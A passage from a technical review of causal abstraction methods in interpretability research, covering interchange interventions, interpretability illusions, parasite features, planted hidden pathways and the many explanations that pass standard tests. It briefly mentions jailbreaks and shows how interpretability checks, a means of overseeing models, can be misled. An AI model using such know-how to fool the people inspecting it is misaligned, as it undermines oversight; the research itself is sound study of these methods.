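| Multiple-choice questions | extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
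| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Simulation is ahead on all of these changed prompts, though only narrowly in the last row, whereas the probe beats it on three of the five tasks with ordinary prompts. Huang and colleagues tried ten changes in all, and simulation came first in eight.

In the city task, they also varied how misleading the examples were. Each prompt began with two cities from one country and then asked about a city somewhere else. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% of the time with examples from Suriname. The confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between these two versions, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

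Causality may not account for the whole advantage, because simulation also uses the algorithm and runs the model many more times than the probe does. A fairer comparison is to train the same kind of probe on the causal variables. This probe did better than the one at the last word for six of the ten changes and about equally well for the other four, which belong to the two tasks where the causal variable is itself at the last word. With the lira sign, the ordinary probe scored 0.63, the probe on the causal variables 0.69, and simulation 0.86, so knowing where the variables are helped a little and simulating the algorithm helped much more.

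Huang and colleagues give good evidence that causal matches can be useful for prediction, but they don't show that predictive success identifies the right match. They used algorithms that earlier studies had already supported, and they searched for the variables only with rotations. They didn't test whether a match made with a reversible network would predict mistakes equally well. They also predicted only whether the model would be right, not which wrong answer it would give.

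Matches with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but some in early layers had high IIA and predicted mistakes poorly. The researchers think the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. If the mistake happens later, a variable can be a real part of the mechanism without helping to predict the mistake.

### What carries a finding to new inputs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an experiment on a network supports claims only about the prompts tested, unless researchers add assumptions. For example, if changing certain activations makes a model refuse the harmful requests in a test, that result alone doesn't show that the change will work on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. The paper cites real cases of results that failed to generalise,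 including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers show that changing a component affects the output, then call that component *the* circuit for the behaviour. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues don't conclude from it that the findings are unreliable.

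They argue that success on even a well-chosen test supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail elsewhere. This is a problem for the three-pairs experiment, where two algorithms passed. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that a good score in an alignment search can't replace a statement of the assumptions that a causal claim needs.

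Another approach is to predict where a match will hold. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a procedure that groups inputs by whether swaps between them work as the algorithm predicts, then trains a classifier to sort inputs outside the sample into the same groups.

### What "native" means

Geiger and colleagues expect a match to hold for new cases when the algorithm's variables correspond to parts "native to how the system works", and not when those parts are foreign to it. On this account, the problem with the circuit is that its B2 is foreign, since the circuit never uses whether the last two inputs are equal.

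They don't define "native" separately, and one obvious definition, that a part is native whenever its match carries over to new inputs, would be circular. Native matches would then carry over by definition, so calling a part native wouldn't explain why its match carries over. To avoid this, researchers need a way to recognise native parts without first looking at new inputs.

Linear maps are one candidate. Geiger and colleagues say the idea of native parts may partly justify the focus on linear maps, but they expect researchers will also have to deal with more complicated arrangements that training naturally produces. Linearity can also be misleading. The match for the carried 1 in addition, which Sutter and colleagues consider spurious, used a linear map and held on sums outside the map's training data. Yet the model still added almost as well after the researchers removed the part of its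 activations that the map used.

Another test is to remove a part and see whether the system still works. In the circuit, permanently fixing D1 at 0 changes none of the answers, so D1, which supposedly stores B1, does nothing. This test needs no new inputs. It isn't conclusive in language models, which can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so removing a part may do little harm even if the model normally uses it.

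The circuit also bears on whether successful prediction makes a match explanatory or is only evidence that it is. We can see that the pairwise algorithm misdescribes the circuit without testing it on arrows, because D1 has no effect and nothing compares the last two inputs. The algorithm would still be wrong about the circuit's steps if the circuit never received a new item or learned anything again. On this reading, a failure to predict new cases is a sign of a bad match, but the match is bad because of the causal structure.

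Geiger and colleagues would reply that this reading assumes D1 and D2 are the circuit's real parts. In trained networks, the neurons often aren't the right parts, and researchers have to rotate the activations to find the variables. Saying which description shows the real parts requires some further standard, and prediction provides one. They also suggest that our sense that the circuit "doesn't really" use the pairwise algorithm comes from our expectations about good explanations.

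This reply is fair, but if a system never changes and its inputs are all listed, the standard of predicting new cases gives no reason to prefer the description with D1 and D2. It seems better to treat prediction as evidence about which parts a system uses, even though nobody has yet fully defined what those parts are.

### Compressions that also predict

Predicting new cases isn't enough for explanation, because a compressed weight file can be used to predict every output and explains nothing. With the training script and any new data, it could also be used to predict the effects of further training. Geiger and colleagues can exclude such descriptions because they want explanations to be compact and suited to the people who use them. But this again requires that a person be able to work with the description, which was Wilkenfeld's reason for excluding them.

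The equality task itself is a harder case. Suppose a network solves it for every input it is given. The sentence "it outputs yes when both pairs are equal or both are unequal" then predicts all its answers. This sentence is short and people can use it, but it doesn't describe any intermediate steps. The pairwise algorithm predicts more only if the network makes mistakes, learns something new or undergoes an intervention.

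This makes Huang and colleagues' choice to study mistakes a good one, but they compared simulation only with confidence scores and probes, not with short rules about the prompts, such as "expect a mistake when the price is close to one of the limits". Such a rule might do worse than simulation, especially if it were based only on familiar prompts, just as the simplified bracket networks failed on new inputs because they had lost details that mattered there. But Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well a good short rule would do.

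Geiger and colleagues see brevity as compatible with causal matching. When people guess at an algorithm, they look for one that is simple, compact and general. A system that learns to handle new cases may well favour the same kind of algorithm, because simple general rules carry over better than memorised examples. Geiger and colleagues cite studies in which both people and neural networks learn in ways consistent with compression, and suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as they replace memorised answers with something more like an algorithm. If this is right, it helps explain why short algorithms often match trained networks and predict their behaviour.

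This makes a simple algorithm a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't show which simple algorithm a network uses. In the task with three pairs, "q and (p or r)" is shorter than "(p and q) or (q and r)", but Sutter and colleagues built the longer algorithm into one of their networks, so choosing the shorter one would be wrong for that network. The training was artificial, so this example provides little evidence about what networks learn by themselves.

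Sutter and colleagues also examined networks trained on the same task in the ordinary way. In these networks, rotations matched the shorter algorithm better than the longer one, especially in the later layers, as Geiger and colleagues would expect. But the longer algorithm had matched those layers better earlier in training than it did at the end. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned the longer algorithm first and then stored its variables in a non-linear form that rotations can't detect. If this hypothesis is correct, the shorter algorithm is the wrong explanation here too.

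## Whether interventions reveal a mechanism or create one

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones rules out the lookup tables that make unrestricted matching uninformative, but a swap made with a linear map can still mislead. Every swap combines activations from two runs, possibly in a way that no input ever produces. If the network then gives the predicted answer, it may have computed it with a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs.

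### Two idle directions that work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it always equals x. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, always holds 0.

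Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A swap that replaces the network's record of its input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap copies from the source | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
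| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal swap copies the sum of the first two neurons and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum goes from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the neurons become 3 and 2. The second neuron, which is 0 on every input, now adds 4 to the output. Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the first neuron doesn't affect the output and the second is the same on every input. The diagonal swap changes the output by using the difference in the first neuron to change the second. DAS could find this diagonal as easily as the third neuron, since both have an IIA of 100%.

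Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected, the second dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion. The illusion can arise in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers in a transformer, because they have many causally disconnected directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers computed from them, so the neurons' activations can vary along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything later.

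Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in a task where the model has to continue a text with the right name. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention components in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in later layers use that record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups and contributes very little.

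The researchers used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names in that MLP layer, and another in the residual stream just after it. The residual stream is a running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers take their input from. They measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each swap removed. A result above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average after the swap.

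| What the swap copies | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying components can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

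Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer, but swapping just one direction inside it removes almost half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappears when the swap leaves out the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect anything by itself. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the layer has learned.

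They got a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction in an MLP layer could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction or swapped the whole layer. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to this kind of intervention. This would explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that apparently don't store them.

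### Whether the illusion is one

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that using directions with no effect of their own is not in itself unfaithful. A network's inputs make its activations vary in certain directions, and not all of these directions need to affect later layers. Most genuine representations will therefore also have a disconnected part.

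To show this, they applied the removal test to the third neuron of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of this neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along what remains changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The direction is genuine, but it counts as an illusion under the test because it loses 80% of its effect.

The 80% loss that Wu and colleagues report depends on the length of the vector used in the swap. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, but this one has a length of about 0.45. They say that rescaling it would increase the loss, but rescaling actually removes the loss and gives an output of 5. The diagonal direction then passes the test as well. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. Either way, the test can't pick out the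 genuine direction in this network, as Wu and colleagues say.

They also point out that the network has more than one correct description. Its output can be written as the sum of three terms: the first neuron plus the second, the second minus the first, and the third. For an input of 1, this gives 1 − 1 + 1. In this description, the network carries its input along three routes, two of which cancel, and the diagonal swap changes only one of them, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network. For GPT-2, they think it unlikely that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel. The result with random weights supports their view, since a layer that has learned nothing is very unlikely to contain a mechanism for ordering names.

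Wu and colleagues have a better case against the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. By the usual standard of IIA, DAS had failed to find the variable there. The right name's lead over the other name can also shrink without changing the answer. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but it is still ahead. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects this large would together change the answer. In the experiment on facts, each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it might not have worked for others.

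*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the diagonal swap in the small network has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole layer, whereas in GPT-2, swapping the direction removes 46.7% of the lead and swapping the whole layer removes none. An effect that appears only when someone swaps part of a layer is a reason for suspicion. Still, neither experiment on language models produced a spurious match with a high score on new examples, which is the result that would trouble users of DAS most.

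### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues produced such matches. They imagine taking a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") and adding a neuron that holds −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, it doesn't change the model's behavior.

Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another direction in the same layer controls the verb, giving "is" below 0 and "are" above 0, and its value is −0.5 for both subjects. If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", a swap along the diagonal between the two directions changes their sum from −1.5 to 0.5 and leaves their difference unchanged. The gender neuron is then 0 and the verb direction is 0.5, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model used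 the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't, with a steering direction, which changes the output when someone moves the activations far enough along it. Unlike the disconnected direction in an interpretability illusion, the discriminative direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The feature is parasitic because the model normally uses the two directions independently.

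Sutter and colleagues don't define "independently" exactly, but they offer two signs of it. One is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't change the other's thresholds.

Their theorem says when an invertible linear map can join two such directions. It assumes that:

- a steering direction exists, with a threshold on each side beyond which the output is always of one kind;
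- a discriminative direction exists, with all inputs that have the property on one side and all others on the other side, and a clear gap between them;
- the two directions don't lie on the same line, and inputs of the same class are close enough together along the discriminative direction.

The last assumption has to hold because the map must move activations across a threshold when the base and source differ in the property, but not when they agree. A linear map can read a difference along one direction and write a multiple of it along another:

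new activations = base + (difference between source and base along the first direction) × (second direction)

Suppose one class lies below −1 on the discriminative direction and the other above 1, and inputs within a class differ by at most 0.1. On the steering direction, ordinary activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. A map that doubles the difference between two inputs on the discriminative direction moves the steering activation by at least 4 when the inputs belong to different classes, and 1.5 is enough to reach the far threshold from anywhere in the ordinary range. When the inputs share a class, the map moves the activation by at most 0.2, which is less than the distance of 0.5 from the ordinary range to the nearer threshold.

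A rotation has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the difference, so the corresponding theorem for rotations requires the classes to be further apart, beyond −1.5 and 1.5 in this example. It also limits how much inputs of the same class may vary along both directions.

The theorem's proof assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers, but the theorem doesn't state this. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the network can match the algorithm only if it already did before the swap. The model with the extra neuron doesn't meet this assumption, because it outputs "the woman is" while the rule about gender requires "are". For such a model, the proof covers only swaps between inputs of different classes. The assumption holds for a network that already solves the task, as in the addition experiment below.

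### Gender, verbs and a carried 1

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies another linear map to two of the new coordinates. A swap copies the first of these two coordinates.

The first test of the rule about gender and verbs used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The map was fitted to 400 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and tested on 50 new pairs. Swaps that copied from a feminine subject made plural verbs much more likely, although English has no such rule. Rotations had a smaller but noticeable effect. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better than the more flexible map, so restricting the search to rotations does not reliably prevent this problem.

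The second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 that rotations can't find in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 but 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying this variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps in layer 20 gave the predicted answer in at least 96.6% of new cases.

To see what the map captured, Sutter and colleagues plotted its two coordinates. They moved randomly chosen inputs to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. They also marked where the original inputs lay.

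For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lie in the region where it produces plural verbs, so moving from one group to the other changes the output. For the carried 1, the two groups of sums lie apart on one diagonal, but both are in a region where the output doesn't change. The regions that add or subtract 10 lie along the other diagonal. Moving straight from one group to the other therefore has no effect, and the swap works only because the map turns that movement onto the other diagonal. The plot for gender and verbs looks the same.

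The right angle between the diagonals is less informative than it looks, because a linear map can change angles. The genuine case differs from the other two in which region a group of inputs lies in, and an invertible map can't change that.

The researchers also removed both coordinates from Llama's activations, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead gave 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce. It is still far smaller than the drop that losing the carried 1 should cause. The units digits add up to 10 or more in about 45% of random sums, and a model that never carried would get all of those wrong.

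Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss. The same kind of map could also make the carried 1 change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6% accuracy. Nobody would propose an algorithm in which carrying a 1 adds 7 to the total, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the variable.

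In another test, a text describes something as good or bad, and Llama then has to name the sentiment. With the right map, swaps could make the answer depend on whether the text was about food or entertainment. On average, the swaps made the intended word 37 times more likely relative to the other word. Wu and colleagues' defence of disconnected directions doesn't cover these cases, because the objection here is that the swaps join properties there is no reason for the model to connect.

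### Activations outside their normal range

Parasite features and interpretability illusions both rely on states that the network would not reach from the same input by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such states are. Suppose the network's states for a class of inputs fill a two-dimensional disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

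The researchers also measured activations after three common kinds of intervention in language models, including swaps with Boundless DAS. All three moved the activations away from their normal distribution, even where they had the intended effect on behaviour.

Interventions that produce unusual activations are often harmless. Later layers may not respond to the direction in which the activations have moved, or may use only the sign of a number that has become unusually large. The change matters when the unusual activations switch on a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

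The paper gives an example of a network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It has three hidden neurons and answers A if any of them is active. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second neuron, and no ordinary input activates the third. A common intervention adds the average difference between A and B to a B input. This changes the answer to A for both B inputs in the example. In one case, the first neuron produces that answer, as it does for some ordinary A inputs. In the other, only the third neuron is active, so the network gives the right answer through a neuron it never uses on ordinary inputs.

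Interventions can also cause a problem that testing misses. An extended version of the network has a third answer, C, which depends partly on a separate context value. On ordinary inputs, no context value below 1 produces C. After the intervention, the network still answers A for low context values but switches to C above 0.75. Someone who tested only low values would miss the switch, and nobody can test every context in a language model.

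Whether this is harmful depends on the claim being made. Using a silent neuron may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control the output, but it should concern a researcher who wants to know how the network produces its answers.

As a partial remedy, the researchers changed how DAS learns its map. They averaged natural activations that already had the variable values a swap was supposed to produce, and added a penalty when the swap produced activations far from this average. In a language model with seven billion weights, a mild penalty brought the activations closer to normal without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, maps trained this way also worked better on classes they had not seen. The researchers emphasise that smaller deviations reduce the risk of activating normally silent parts of the network but don't eliminate it.

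### Whether the available checks are enough

Based on these studies, researchers can check a successful match by removing the subspace to see whether the network still does the task, plotting where the inputs lie relative to the regions that change the output, and testing whether the swap keeps activations within their normal range.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions can succeed by activating hidden pathways. They added such pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but unusual activations could switch them on. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and off to see which successes depended on them.

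Distance from normal activations was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention used the model's own mechanism or a planted pathway. Two standard measures of distance did worse than guessing in every model when the task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to normal activations than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to switch the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

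DAS also tended to find the planted pathways. When it learned its direction in a model containing the more easily visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. On a task with singular and plural verbs, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model. Gradient descent looks for a direction that produces the right answers, whether or not that direction uses the model's own route.

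Examining later layers works better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The scores below show how well each method distinguishes successes that rely on a planted pathway from genuine ones. As before, guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Pathways that push single neurons out of range | Pathways that use only unusual combinations |
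|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal activations at the swap | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons within their range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

The second kind of pathway is harder to detect because every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped detect it for some models and tasks, but no method was reliably better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

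The planted pathways show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that use such neurons, since the same measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted successes that relied on unusual combinations. Liu and Chen did find suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When they kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the real variable, about 30% of its successes on the verb task depended on neurons outside their normal range.

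Keeping activations normal may not catch parasite features either. Their steering direction can be one that the model uses regularly, so a swap may produce a state that normally occurs on different inputs. Removal has the weakness that Sutter and colleagues mention, but it can also fail in the opposite way. In the model with the extra gender neuron, the parasitic subspace contains the real direction for verb number, so removing the subspace would damage ordinary agreement and make the parasite look like a necessary part of the mechanism.

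The plot detects both parasites that Sutter and colleagues drew, so it is the most useful of the three checks for this problem. But it shows whether inputs lie where the output matches, and a closely related variable could produce the same plot. The subspace in BERT that seemed to hold the relation between two words actually held the words themselves. It might well have passed all three checks, since the model may really use it, but the researchers would still have been wrong about which step of the algorithm the model had completed.

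## Choosing among several models that all match

Even if every intervention were trustworthy, a network could still match several high-level models. We then couldn't tell from matching alone which of them explains the network.

### The two extreme matches

Every network matches itself perfectly. If each neuron counts as its own high-level variable, the high-level model and the network are the same model, so every intervention has the same effect in both. Such a high-level model only restates the weights that researchers wanted to explain.

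At the other extreme is a model with two variables, the input and the output, and one rule that computes the output from the input. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that any behaviour fits such a model. All the neurons in between go into the leftover cluster, so interventions on them don't have to match anything. For the small equality network, the rule could be "yes if the number of ones is even". This rule matches perfectly because causal matching ruled out parity only when the count of ones was a step in the model, and here it isn't.

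Some well-known methods match only a network's inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the network's outputs on inputs close to a given one. The tree may have many internal steps, but LIME doesn't compare any of them with the network's, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently. Geiger and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate match with a two-variable model.

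Many models lie between the extremes. One example is bubble sort, a program that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

| What the model keeps | Its content for the list 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|
| Every comparison | 3 > 2, swap; 3 > 1, swap; 2 > 1, swap; 2 < 3, keep |
| The list after each pass | 3, 2, 1 → 2, 1, 3 → 1, 2, 3 |
| The input and the result | 3, 2, 1 → 1, 2, 3 |

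All three models are correct, and each follows from the one above it by leaving variables out. The choice among them depends on what someone wants to know. Explaining why the program is slow on long lists, for example, requires a model that includes at least the passes. The last model fits every program that sorts. Choosing the shortest model would always select the last one, so brevity is a useful criterion only after someone has set a minimum amount of inner detail for an explanation. Causal matching doesn't set that minimum.

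Choosing between models is harder when they have about the same amount of detail but have different steps, or have the same steps in different places.

### How many explanations pass the tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could test nearly every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one input is 1.

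They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the task alone. They tested every combination of neurons and connections by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave every right answer. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. On average, 535.8 sets of operations fitted each circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

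They also started with two algorithms for the task and looked for them in the network, as users of DAS do. They assigned each algorithm's steps to different groups of neurons and tested each assignment with interchange interventions. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, though only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

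### What the large numbers include

Many of the matching explanations differ only in parts that don't affect the answer. If ten connections have no effect on the answer, a circuit can include or omit each of them, which gives 1,024 circuits that are otherwise identical.

Other matching models differ only in wording. For a second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logical formulas for "exclusive or", and four matched. The first computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1" and checks that both statements are true. The second uses the same neurons but stores the opposite of each statement. The other two are also a pair of opposites, and they contain a redundant check that at least one input is 1. So the four formulas express two algorithms, and brevity is a reason to prefer the one without the redundant check.

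Further interventions would rule out some of the remaining interpretations. One neuron in this network takes its input from two others, which represent "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Under some interpretations, the neuron computes whether either statement is true. Under others, it only copies the first. These interpretations disagree only when the first statement is false and the second is true. No input to the network produces that combination, because if neither input is 1, they can't both be 1. But a researcher can create it by setting the first of the two neurons to its value from a run on (1, 1) and the second to its value from a run on (0, 0). The response of the neuron they feed into would then be evidence against one of the interpretations.

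The placements could also face a stricter test. In this network, "not both" sits in the second neuron of the first hidden layer, while "at least one" could apparently sit in either the first neuron or the third. Each placement passed every test that swapped one variable at a time. Two of those tests left the layer in these states:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Answer required |
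|---|---|---|---|
| from 0, 0 | from 0, 0 | from 0, 1 | yes, if the third neuron holds "at least one" |
| from 0, 0 | from 0, 1 | from 0, 1 | no, if the first neuron holds "at least one" |

If both placements passed, the network gave different answers for the two states. The states differ only in the second neuron, and "not both" is true for 0, 0 as well as for 0, 1, so under either placement they stand for the same high-level values and should give the same answer. Each placement must therefore fail a test that sets both variables at once. The full definition of causal abstraction requires such tests, and the small equality network passed 4,096 of them.

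These objections reduce the number of explanations but don't show that only one would remain. Méloux and colleagues are right that a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't establish that an explanation is unique.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". They varied how common the words were in the training text and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

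The circuits had different connections, even when the searches used equally common words. However, circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from runs with rare and common words were also interchangeable. The different connections therefore do not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

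To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in these networks differed in both what they did and how they were connected. The copying circuits are therefore probably samples of one mechanism, with different optional connections. The researchers didn't examine individual features or word positions, where the copying circuits could still differ.

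### When two inputs always agree

When the set of inputs is limited, a wrong match can pass every permitted intervention test. Suppose a network has inputs x1 and x2. One hidden neuron copies x1, another copies x2, and the output copies the first hidden neuron, so only x1 affects the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1.

The high-level model is a chain of three variables, a cause, a middle step and a result, each a copy of the one before. If we pair the cause with x1, the model describes the network correctly. Now pair the cause with x2 instead, and the middle step with the first hidden neuron. The model then implies that x2 produces the output, which is false, but it passes every test:

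| Input | Intervention on the middle step | Network's output | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input 1, 0 would expose the mistake, because the network outputs 1 and the model gives 0.

Researchers study a mechanism to learn how the network computes, so that they can predict what it will do on inputs they haven't tried. If they find that a network adds its two inputs, they can predict its answer to any sum. The model with the wrong pairing matches the network completely when the inputs are equal, but it predicts the wrong output for 1, 0. Researchers could add the condition "valid only when x1 equals x2", which would make all the remaining predictions true, but the model would still be wrong about the cause.

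A match guarantees nothing about untested inputs, because a second network could always behave like the first on every tested input and differently on a new one. That is a problem for prediction in general. In this example, though, we can see the whole mechanism, and the model describes it incorrectly even for the inputs in the table.

We can't choose between the pairings by length, since both are equally long, as are the two pairings for the small equality network. Setting x2 to 1 while leaving x1 at 0 distinguishes them. This intervention is always possible in a neural network, even if that combination of values never occurs in use. In practice, it is hard to notice that two properties always vary together. If every French text in a test set is about food, the results won't show whether a neuron responds to the language or to the topic.

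### Treating some rivals as the same explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two algorithms are equivalent as explanations if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, storing a statement and storing its opposite are equivalent, because the same neuron can be read either way. Like matching, the standard depends on which maps are allowed. If only rotations are allowed, the two algorithms for the task with three pairs of items are not equivalent, because each of the specially trained networks matched only one of them perfectly. If any map is allowed, nearly all algorithms for a task would be equivalent, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

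Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing two networks directly:

1. They make a variant of the first network by changing parts that don't affect the task.
2. They check whether the first network's activations are more like the variant's or more like the second network's. Activations count as alike if a linear map can turn one set into the other.
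3. They do the same for the second network, and repeat the procedure many times.

If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tested this on networks that check whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Four of their algorithms sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. There were 100 networks for each algorithm, and networks that shared an algorithm scored high. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

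On the task of continuing a text with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the method doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It also relies on earlier circuit analyses to determine which parts of a language model are safe to change, and such analyses can produce different results each time, as they did with the 75 copying circuits.

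*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves a more exact result about a single network. Suppose each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. Every match built on those blocks still holds if we rewrite the coordinates inside a block in any invertible way, or move them to new positions while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any other rewriting breaks at least one such match, though a particular match may still hold.

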